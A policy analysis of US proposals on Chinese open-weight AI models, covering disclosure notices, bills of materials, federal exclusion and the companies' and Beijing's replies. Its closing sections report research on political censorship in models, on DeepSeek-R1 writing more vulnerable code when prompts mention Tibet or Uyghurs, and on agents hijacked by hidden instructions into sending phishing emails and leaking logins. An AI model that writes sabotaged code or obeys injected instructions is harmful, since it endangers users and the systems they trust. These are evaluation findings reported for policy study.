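The vendor would list Qwen in the chatbot's bill of materials, which the bank could read before signing the contract. The bank could then ask where the model runs, test it, or buy something else. Its customers would still learn nothing unless the bank told them, because bills of materials for ordinary software usually pass from supplier to buyer. Congress could, however, require companies to publish them or send them to a regulator.

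A provenance standard would settle what belongs on the list. Without one, a vendor could truthfully call its chatbot American because Americans did the last round of training. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by Cisco, the network equipment maker, on how a country-of-origin label can conceal the models a product derives from and the behaviour and security risks it inherited from them.

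Another bill before Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would have the government itself publish information about Chinese models. The three approaches compare as follows.

| Measure | Who provides the information | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure plan | A US company that uses a Chinese model | The fact that it uses one | The public |
| AI bill of materials, in the usual form | The supplier of an AI product | The models, data and software inside the product | The buyer |
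| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | The Commerce Department | The risks, cost, adoption and performance of leading foreign models | The public |

Companies that buy their AI from somebody else need the bill of materials to post an accurate website notice. Airbnb knows that it uses Qwen because it chose the model itself, but the bank can't be sure until its vendor tells it. If the administration required notices first, the companies that had looked most carefully into their own software would have the most to disclose, and a company that had never asked its vendors could in good faith post no notice.

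There is a good case for having suppliers first tell buyers what is in their products, after which the government could decide which of those facts the public needs. This reverses the order in which the two steps reached the news. It would take longer and would not produce the quick embarrassment that Reuters' sources seemed to want.

### Exclusion from federal work and critical infrastructure

The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. In the title of their press release, reproduced by Targeted News Service, they urge "removal" of the models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, so they evidently have existing uses in mind as well as new ones.

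Part of the exclusion the chairmen recommended was already in place. On 19 October, Moolenaar responded to a Department of Homeland Security order that banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order covered only DeepSeek, so it would not have applied to Alibaba's Qwen, the Chinese model on the Federal Register's website a month earlier. The chairmen's recommendation would extend the exclusion to Chinese developers in general and to the work of the agencies' contractors.

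Both men had wanted this kind of exclusion before their investigation began. In December 2025 they joined other Republicans in urging the Department of War to list DeepSeek and sixteen other companies as Chinese military companies, which would have restricted the department's contracts with them. The investigation may have narrowed their position, since the April letters treated Airbnb's use of Qwen as a national security matter in itself, while the November recommendations reserve exclusion for sensitive work.

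Airbnb and DoorDash could keep using Qwen and Kimi under the exclusions unless they took on federal contracts, because holiday rentals and food delivery are not sensitive work. Anysphere is a harder case, because a programmer at a defence contractor or a power company might use Cursor to write code for sensitive systems. Still, most of what the chairmen investigated would fall outside the bans they propose. That is probably why Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan, which would cover consumer companies that the exclusions would not.

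Exclusion targets the risk more closely than a public notice does, because a water plant operator has much more to lose from a faulty or compromised model than an Airbnb guest asking about a refund. Agencies can also write the exclusion into contracts, so a supplier that dislikes it can decline the work. But a contractor can't certify that its products contain no Chinese model unless it knows what its own suppliers used, so this proposal also relies on the bill of materials.

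The remaining recommendations, that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models and launch an American open-weight initiative, would ask little of the companies that use Chinese models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that the report mattered because it explained the risk of America failing to compete seriously in low-cost open models. A week later, Uren (2026) drew a similar lesson in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*. The chairmen put "Build the American Alternative" first among their recommendations but gave it about one page, compared with three on knowing what is running and five on sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

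### The dependence argument

The chairmen's main reason for acting now is what happened with telephone networks. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment.

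They give a similar account of DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Police departments, farmers, surveyors and power companies already relied on its drones when the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee document argues that in each case the response came too late despite an early warning.

The chairmen think China is deliberately repeating this with AI. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy have written of combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which means selling cheaply abroad and making it hard for users to leave. According to the chairmen, the leading Chinese developers lose money heavily and stay in business with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders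 and subsidised computing power. American developers struggle to match the resulting prices.

Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that adopted a free model could therefore have to pay for the next one, or be unable to get it.

Others had made much the same argument earlier in the year. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which in turn brings more adoption. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the free models with Huawei's strategy, saying that developers give away the weights, sell products and services around them, and profit from the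 dependence. This makes commercial sense, because a developer doesn't have to earn anything from the weights if users later rent its cloud servers.

Training a model and running it are separate costs, so the claim about subsidised prices should be assessed separately for each. State money may well explain how a Chinese lab can afford to train a large model and give it away. It can't fully explain why the model is cheap to run in America, where independent hosts buy their own chips and electricity. One such host, Morph, has undercut DeepSeek's own price and has no obvious reason to lose money to help Beijing.

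OpenAI already matches or undercuts some of the Chinese prices, but with closed models, which don't suit a company that wants to hold the weights. The chairmen's complaint about the lack of American competition is much stronger for open weights than for cheap AI in general.

### How far the comparison with Huawei holds

A carrier with Huawei equipment still needs Huawei for spare parts and software updates, whereas a company that has downloaded Qwen already has everything it needs to run that version. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If Alibaba went bankrupt or Beijing banned AI exports, Airbnb's customer service agent could keep answering guests as before.

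*AI Confusion*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes the concern of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the developer of an open-weight model can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse after release. This is a serious problem if the user is a criminal, but it protects an honest company that is worried about being cut off by China. Critics of Chinese open weights can reasonably argue that the models are dangerous because nobody can recall them, but that argument is inconsistent with claiming that China could recall them.

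Companies that use these models still depend on the developers for future versions. A company that keeps using an old model falls further behind its competitors each month, and a developer can attach stricter terms to its next release. Even so, switching to another model is far easier than replacing a radio on a cell tower. Many American hosts offer dozens of models, and switching a simple chatbot may only require rewriting some instructions and running tests. It takes longer for a company like Thomson Reuters, which would have to repeat much of its retraining on a new model.

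The chairmen say replacing a model could take months. For one company that is a nuisance, though a much smaller one than the telecom programme, and it isn't obvious why taxpayers would pay for it outside the government's own systems. Smalley reports that the chairmen also warn that removing the models from the whole country could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The two estimates could both be right if thousands of companies have to find and replace models they didn't know they had, but then most of the delay would come from finding them.

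Models also go out of date much faster than drones or cell towers. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 as its top model within about three months. If the government restricted only new Chinese models, as it did with DJI's drones, companies would replace many of the old ones within a year or two as they upgraded. Some would stay in use longer, since no supplier can retire them.

The comparison with Huawei is weakest on the risk of being cut off and strongest on the difficulty of finding what is already in use. It probably understates that difficulty, because a cell tower has an address and a radio has its manufacturer's name on it, while a retrained model may have neither. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than Meta's and Google's models have combined. Many of these are probably experiments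 that no business uses, but the count also leaves out derivatives that companies keep to themselves.

Even Chinese hardware has been hard to remove. In August, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a House investigation had found Chinese telecom firms still had footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns. If officials lose track of Chinese companies in a heavily regulated industry, they are unlikely to do better with model files on private servers.

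This is a good argument for keeping records early. A developer who picks Qwen today can record that in a minute, but an investigator in 2030 may never be able to identify the original model after three rounds of retraining. The argument supports the bill of materials more than a public notice. It holds even if the Chinese models turn out to be harmless, because the same records would help with a flaw in an American one. It does little to support exclusion, which needs evidence that the models are risky in the places the government would remove them from.

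### Bills before Congress

Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page *H.R. 10152 (119th)*. Five days later, a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee passed it, the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It was one of twelve bills on the agenda that day, according to the legislative news service Legis1. Others concerned supply chains and European sustainability rules, as Dress and Whitford (2026) reported in *US House panel advances bills on AI, supply chains, corporate duty restrictions*.

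As Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) describes it, the bill would have the Commerce Department promote American open models by identifying what stops people from adopting them, working with companies and start-ups, and developing policies to help them compete. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" on risks to personal and proprietary data, supply-chain security, accuracy, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and whether they could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would publish its findings and compare the foreign models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

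This part of the bill would not require companies to announce anything. An Airbnb guest could read the government's assessment of Qwen but would not learn from it that Airbnb uses the model. The disclosure plan would tell the guest that Airbnb uses Qwen, but not what testers found. Evans's approach seems the better place to start, because a notice about a Chinese model is more useful when readers can look up the test results, and a careful assessment might show that some uses need no notice.

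The bill could also be hard to apply to derivatives. It would promote models that US persons develop and make available, and exclude those from "covered nations" or entities they control. If an American start-up retrained Qwen on medical questions and published the new weights, a US person would have developed and released a model, but Alibaba would have done most of the work. If that model qualifies, the Commerce Department could end up promoting what is largely Alibaba's model, and if it doesn't, someone has to decide how much retraining makes a model American.

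Two Senate bills deal with related subjects, but neither is meant to make American companies disclose which models they use. S. 5252, which has bipartisan support, is intended to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. It went to the Senate banking committee on 5 August, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)*. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require a report on China's strength in AI within 180 days.

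Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Evans, Husted and Warner would then have to introduce theirs again. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The chairmen published their recommendations six weeks before this Congress ends, so any that need legislation will likely be left to the next one.

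## How companies, defenders of open models and Beijing responded

When Reuters asked companies about the disclosure plan in November, Airbnb and Thomson Reuters described how they keep the Chinese models they use under control, and neither argued against the plan. DoorDash and SpaceX, which owns Anysphere, did not immediately respond.

### What the companies use, and what they said

Airbnb said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models", in a statement AsiaOne carried with the Reuters story. A year earlier, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The House chairmen cited that remark as their main concern when they opened their inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*.

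Both descriptions could be true. Airbnb told the House investigators that one customised Qwen model powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and that another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb didn't say whether "overwhelmingly" refers to the number of models, the number of requests or the money spent. If Airbnb sends bulk work to cheap open models, as OpenRouter's customers do, it could use Qwen heavily while spending nearly all its AI budget on American models. It may also have moved some work to American models since Chesky spoke.

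A Thomson Reuters spokesperson said the company had retrained Qwen to meet its standards for "safety, accuracy and neutrality". By mentioning neutrality, the company was presumably responding to the complaint that Chinese models repeat Beijing's views, though Reuters reported no test results. Thomson Reuters had in effect made the disclosure that the plan would require. It had also said what it did to the model and where the model runs, the two facts most useful to a customer.

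DoorDash used Chinese models much more widely than the public knew. Its co-founder Andy Fang had posted on X about the company's use of them, and Reuters described it as sending some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. But DoorDash told the investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, IANS reported. It had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each for computing and operation. The total of at least $125,000 is small for a company of DoorDash's size, but the number of model families suggests more than an experiment with Kimi.

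Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. As the House committees pointed out, spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use the models.

Anysphere is in a different position because it sells a product built on a Chinese model. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, it promoted Composer 2 as comparable to top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost, and later disclosed that it had built the model on Kimi. The day after the chairmen published, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Cursor may now drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk. SpaceX develops its own AI models, so Anysphere has an in-house alternative that most start-ups lack.

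The companies' public answers came at three different moments, and only the November replies to Reuters concern the disclosure plan.

| Company | On the House inquiry, April | On the disclosure plan, November | On the House report, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | No immediate response | Statement | No immediate response |
| Anysphere | No immediate response | No immediate response from SpaceX | No immediate response |
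| DoorDash | Not yet under inquiry | No immediate response | No immediate response |
| Thomson Reuters | Not under inquiry | Confirmed its use of Qwen | Not among the companies examined |

The April column comes from Semafor and the last one from Smalley. Alibaba and Moonshot didn't answer Reuters either.

No trade association, cloud provider, open-source group or American AI lab seems to have commented publicly on the disclosure plan by early December. There was no draft to object to, and a company that objected would have invited questions about which models it runs.

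### The case for the companies that use them

The July letter against broad restrictions, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the best guide to what industry would argue. More than 250 companies and organisations signed it, including DoorDash, SpaceX, Google and OpenAI, but not Airbnb or Anthropic. The signers argued that open weights let a business pay for an expensive model only when a job needs one, keep control of its own data, and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

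The letter never mentions China, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out (CNAS, 2026). A signer could consistently support both open weights and a notice about Chinese ones. Many signers also have a financial interest in open models. Together AI and Fireworks, for example, make their money by hosting them.

Some executives have been more direct, including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI start-up Lindy, who publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to reduce costs, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, so Huang has a commercial interest in their use. A policy of naming and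 shaming will have trouble deterring executives who already promote these models in public.

CNBC noted in July that no law prohibits American companies from adopting Chinese models, although some government departments have banned them internally. The House chairmen don't appear to accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere of breaking any law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog summary based on portions of their report.

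There is a strong case against the notice. Airbnb says it pays Alibaba nothing and sends it no data. Even the House committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. The government would still make Airbnb post a statement that most guests would read as a warning, without telling them what the danger was. If officials have evidence that Qwen is dangerous on an American server, they should publish it, and Airbnb would probably stop using Qwen without needing to be pressured by a notice. Without such evidence, the notice would penalize Airbnb on suspicion alone.

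The companies are entitled to judge the label as a warning, because Reuters' sources described the plan as a way to discourage companies from using the models. Labels can also simply inform people. Clothes carry a country of origin without implying danger, and some guests would want to know a model's origin for reasons unrelated to safety. CNAS wanted a response that would build up evidence about the risks, instead of banning the models or ignoring them. That would address the companies' complaint much better than a notice alone.

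Parts of the companies' case are weaker than they sound. Control of data is a very good argument for Thomson Reuters, which runs Qwen itself, but a weaker one for Airbnb, whose guests' messages go to an outside provider, as they would with a closed American model. The savings also depend on the task, since OpenAI's cheapest model costs less than DeepSeek's own API. "Demonstrated harms" is too strict a standard for a backdoor, which does no harm until someone triggers it.

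### The July argument over official warnings

Four months before Reuters reported the plan, people in the industry were arguing about whether the government should scare companies away from Chinese models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, started the argument on 17 July with a post about Kimi K3. The X user onusoz (2026) reproduced the post in full.

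Ball guessed that the administration would conclude that its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around the use of Chinese open-weight models. It could do this without a ban by telling every agency to issue "soft law", official guidance that isn't binding but that regulated companies hesitate to ignore. His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin reporting that Chinese models may contain backdoors, a claim he said "needn't be that well justified". A bank's lawyers, worried about its next examination, would then tell the engineers to use something else.

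Ball also thought that if officials went too far and frightened the big cloud companies into dropping Chinese models, start-ups would go to "sketchier providers" instead.

Ball calls this a prediction, not a recommendation. The wording mostly supports him, since the passage opens with "I would guess" and ends with the assumption that officials will do some version of it. He also wrote that he might be fine with open-weight models at Kimi K3's level of risk. But the phrases "best strategy" and "happy middle ground" suggest he isn't neutral. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* treated the passage as a prediction but noted that OpenAI, which sells closed models, has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI signed the industry letter a week later, so Ball's post is a poor guide to the company's official position.

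The entrepreneur Will Manidis replied that this would be protectionism without a vote. A tariff or a ban needs a legal basis, and opponents can fight it in Congress or in court. A vague bulletin could protect American labs from the same competition while giving its opponents very little to challenge. Agencies routinely issue warnings without a vote, under powers Congress gave them, and few people object when the warning is sound. Manidis's objection is therefore strongest against the part of Ball's scenario in which the evidence needn't be good.

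Other critics disputed Ball's economics. He had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI, and thought that if they dominated, the state would probably end up providing AI as a public service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answered that both claims "misunderstand how markets create value". In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert described Ball as personally supportive of open models, but warned that many of the people guiding the debate have incentives to play down how good those models are. David Sacks, the outside White House adviser, told Axios, in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), that the danger was "bureaucratic controls" driven by fear and by companies seeking regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit themselves).

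The disclosure plan resembles what Ball predicted, with two differences. First, Ball's bulletins would influence banks and other regulated companies through their regulators, while a website notice would influence companies with a public brand through their customers. Second, if an agency imposed the notice through formal rulemaking, it would normally have to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. Manidis's objection would then be much weaker, though it would apply fully if officials pressured companies to post the notice without a formal rule.

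Ball's worry about sketchy providers also applies to the plan, because the notice would not name the host and so would not help a start-up avoid a bad one.

### Competitive American open models as the remedy

Many critics of restrictions would rather give companies a better American model to download. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that US rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggested that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

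The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, contains the most detailed proposal. They attribute the Chinese models' low prices to competition between the companies that host them. American developers could lower prices the same way by publishing weights, but their open releases are voluntary and one-off, so nobody can plan a product around future releases.

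The leading labs want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without being sued for collusion. Gupta and his co-authors propose that Congress grant it to labs that commit in return to releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

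The schedule is the best part of the idea, because a company that retrains a model on its own data wants to know that a successor is coming. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, also argued in August that America should release open models on a "dependable schedule", and said a ban would be a mistake. He saw Beijing's reported talks on restricting foreign access as an opening for American open models.

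Whether the trade works would depend on how long a delay the labs could insist on. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models, so an American lab that published its weights after six months would be offering a model about as far behind as Amazon's Ergo. The labs would want a long delay because they fear distillation. Anyone with the weights can collect as many answers as they like, and the lab has no account to suspend. The proposal therefore asks the labs to help would-be copiers in exchange for legal protection to fight them, and the labs may decide that the protection isn't worth it.

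The main practical objection is time. A safe harbour would need an act of Congress, which is very unlikely before the new Congress sits in January. Companies would then have to test the new models and move their work over. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to this objection, but the chairmen come close in the House Homeland Security Committee document, where they complain that the response to Huawei and DJI "came far too late".

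Amazon, however, released Ergo's weights without any such deal, and a notice that pushed companies off Qwen before they had a good substitute would mostly cost them money. The chairmen don't treat the two approaches as rivals, since they put American models first in their recommendations. Speed is a reason to start on the models now, but a much weaker reason to shame companies in the meantime, especially as Qwen would keep running in products whose makers saw no need to replace it.

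### Beijing's reply

The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology issues, which would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". It added that China would "resolutely safeguard" its businesses' lawful rights, but didn't threaten any particular response.

Chinese researchers commented on compulsory disclosure eleven weeks before the Reuters story. Tal Feldman, who had built AI models for the US government, had called for a country-of-origin label on any AI product based on a Chinese model in an opinion piece of 29 July. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two colleagues on such measures. The three researchers said compulsory disclosure would give companies more to explain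 in compliance, procurement, financing and dealings with customers.

This is one of the few specific published criticisms of disclosure, and it is a good one. Adding a line to a web page costs almost nothing, but a start-up that does so may then have to answer questions from its investors, its insurers and every large customer's security team. The price comparison between a notice and a ban leaves this out.

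Wang's team also anticipated, in less friendly terms, the reasoning that Reuters' sources later described. They said officials would try to create conditions in which companies "dare not use, do not want to use and cannot publicly use" the models, rather than ban them.

The Global Times article is less reliable elsewhere. Its reporters quoted Ball without the words "I would guess", which turned his forecast into advice. Wang's team also described security tests of Chinese models by American firms and universities as a typical tactic for frightening companies. Some tests may well serve that purpose, but their results can still be correct, and anyone with the weights can repeat them.

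Other Chinese commentators stressed the harm to Americans. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), the industry analyst Xiang Ligang argued that sanctions were unlikely to work and that American developers benefit from Chinese open models too. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) reported that Chinese experts called the inquiry into DoorDash politically driven and expected it to raise costs for American companies and consumers.

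Beijing used its sharpest language on penalties for distillation. On 9 September, the day after the US agencies' advisory on distillation, China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The Foreign Ministry was milder that day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read the specific reports and called for cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

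The embassy made no such promise of countermeasures in its November statement, which fits the administration's reported belief that a notice would anger Beijing less than sanctions would. This is weak evidence, though, because the embassy was answering a reporter's question about an idea that no agency had drafted. If Beijing wanted to retaliate, it could keep its best new models from American users, but that would push companies like Airbnb towards American models, as the notice is meant to do.

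## What risk remains when a Chinese model runs on American servers

Airbnb's main answer to its critics is that it uses Chinese models only through American providers. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the House chairmen, accept that US hosting keeps most data away from China, but they don't accept that it makes the models safe. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee document, they write that a company that adopts a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it".

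The two sides are largely talking about different risks. Hosting a model in the US changes who receives what customers type, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever the developer trained into it.

### Data reaching China

HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* reports that Moolenaar's committee found in an earlier investigation that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. That finding concerns DeepSeek's own service, not self-hosted weights.

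Carelessness can still expose a company that uses a Chinese model on American servers. Some developers publish program files alongside the weights, and running those files without reading them carries the same risk as running any other downloaded software. A company that buys through a marketplace could also have its requests sent to the developer's own servers, because the developer is one of the providers offered there, unless the company restricts which providers it uses. Both problems have ordinary fixes, and companies like Airbnb face little risk from them.

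### Censored and slanted answers

AI services in China must register with the Cyberspace Administration before they launch, and their developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered. A developer can satisfy the censors with a filter that runs outside the model and isn't included when somebody downloads the weights. The developer can also train the model to avoid or reframe certain subjects, and the downloaded weights retain the effects of that training.

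Kimi K3's refusals seem to come from both a filter on Moonshot's API and the model itself. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often nineteen models complied with requests built on political claims, including claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. When the claims were critical of China, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points for ten of the models, but by 64 points for Kimi K3. Moonshot's API returned an error for 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts (27.5%), so the filter can explain less than half of the drop. Most of the rest presumably comes from the model and would remain if it ran on an American server.

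The best-known tests of downloaded weights come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' APIs, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, though that can only be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the other models' weights aren't public. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss, the only one with open weights, compares.

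The models' answers depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, the answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. An American company that tested Z.ai's GLM-Z1 only in English would have found nothing wrong. The model gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese.

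Models that interpret images behave similarly. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared seven Chinese models with two from elsewhere. The Chinese models adopted the Chinese state's framing 18.7% of the time in Chinese and 7.1% in English, compared with 6.4% and 1.6% for the other two. The gap was concentrated on politically sensitive subjects, so a general difference in ability is unlikely to explain it.

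With so few models, a gap between groups can arise by chance. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four Chinese models with four American ones and counts how many of the 70 ways of dividing the eight into two groups of four would produce a gap as large as the real one. By the same reasoning, seven Chinese image models would all score above the other two by chance about once in 36 times. The pattern is probably real, but two models are a weak basis for comparing China with the rest of the world.

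It is less clear whether a company can train the slant out. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar control. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the censorship did not carry over. For example, the DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model described them. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance.

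The two results may not conflict. CTGT trained a separate model on DeepSeek's answers and tested only one such pair of models, whereas a developer who retrains Qwen starts with weights that already contain the slant. Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen, so the Swedish finding is more relevant to its customers.

For most business uses the slant hardly matters. Airbnb guests asking for refunds, for example, are unlikely to bring up Tiananmen Square. The slant matters more to a news or legal service, or to a bank that wants a fair view of risk in the Chinese property market. CTGT's chief executive gave Albergotti the bank example.

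There is little official evidence on propaganda and censorship in newer models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on these topics. CAISI's July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has no section on them. Earlier results were also delayed. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

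### Insecure code

A flaw in a program can be harder to notice than a slanted answer and can go undetected for years. The most detailed study of this problem is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results.

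The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to the model's instructions, such as that the code was for a bank or for an organisation based in Tibet. They ran every task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the code for security. Compared with a person's grades for 85 of the answers, the grading model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

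R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without the added details, close to the 16% that Lawfare reports for a Western open model in the same study. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models almost always complied.

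The Tibet figure is less dramatic than it looks. Each combination produced 250 answers, so if the baseline also used 250, the number of vulnerable programs rose from about 48 to 68. Among 121 combinations, chance alone could produce one or two gaps of that size. CrowdStrike's finding of significant increases for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong is more persuasive, because those are exactly the subjects that a Chinese developer would have trained its model to avoid.

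CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code. It suggested that the bad code might be a side effect of training that taught the model negative associations with the word "Uyghurs", which could make it behave worse in general when the word appears. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Even if the flaws are an unintended result of censorship, the user still gets a broken login page.

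Evidence on later models is weaker. Enterprise DNA, a business technology site, describes a test in which Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt gave them a government persona. Qwen3-Coder's rate of vulnerabilities rose by about 130%, which is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Experts disagreed about the method, and nobody has confirmed that the behaviour was deliberate.

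Hosting the model in the US doesn't prevent these flaws, but code review can catch them. Standard scanning tools look for many of the reported flaws, such as passwords written into the program. If 16% of the programs a Western model writes are vulnerable, a company using that model needs those tools too.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

An agent reads emails, web pages and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. If the model follows those instructions, the attacker has hijacked the agent. The damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only draft replies is much less dangerous than one that can send them.

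In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

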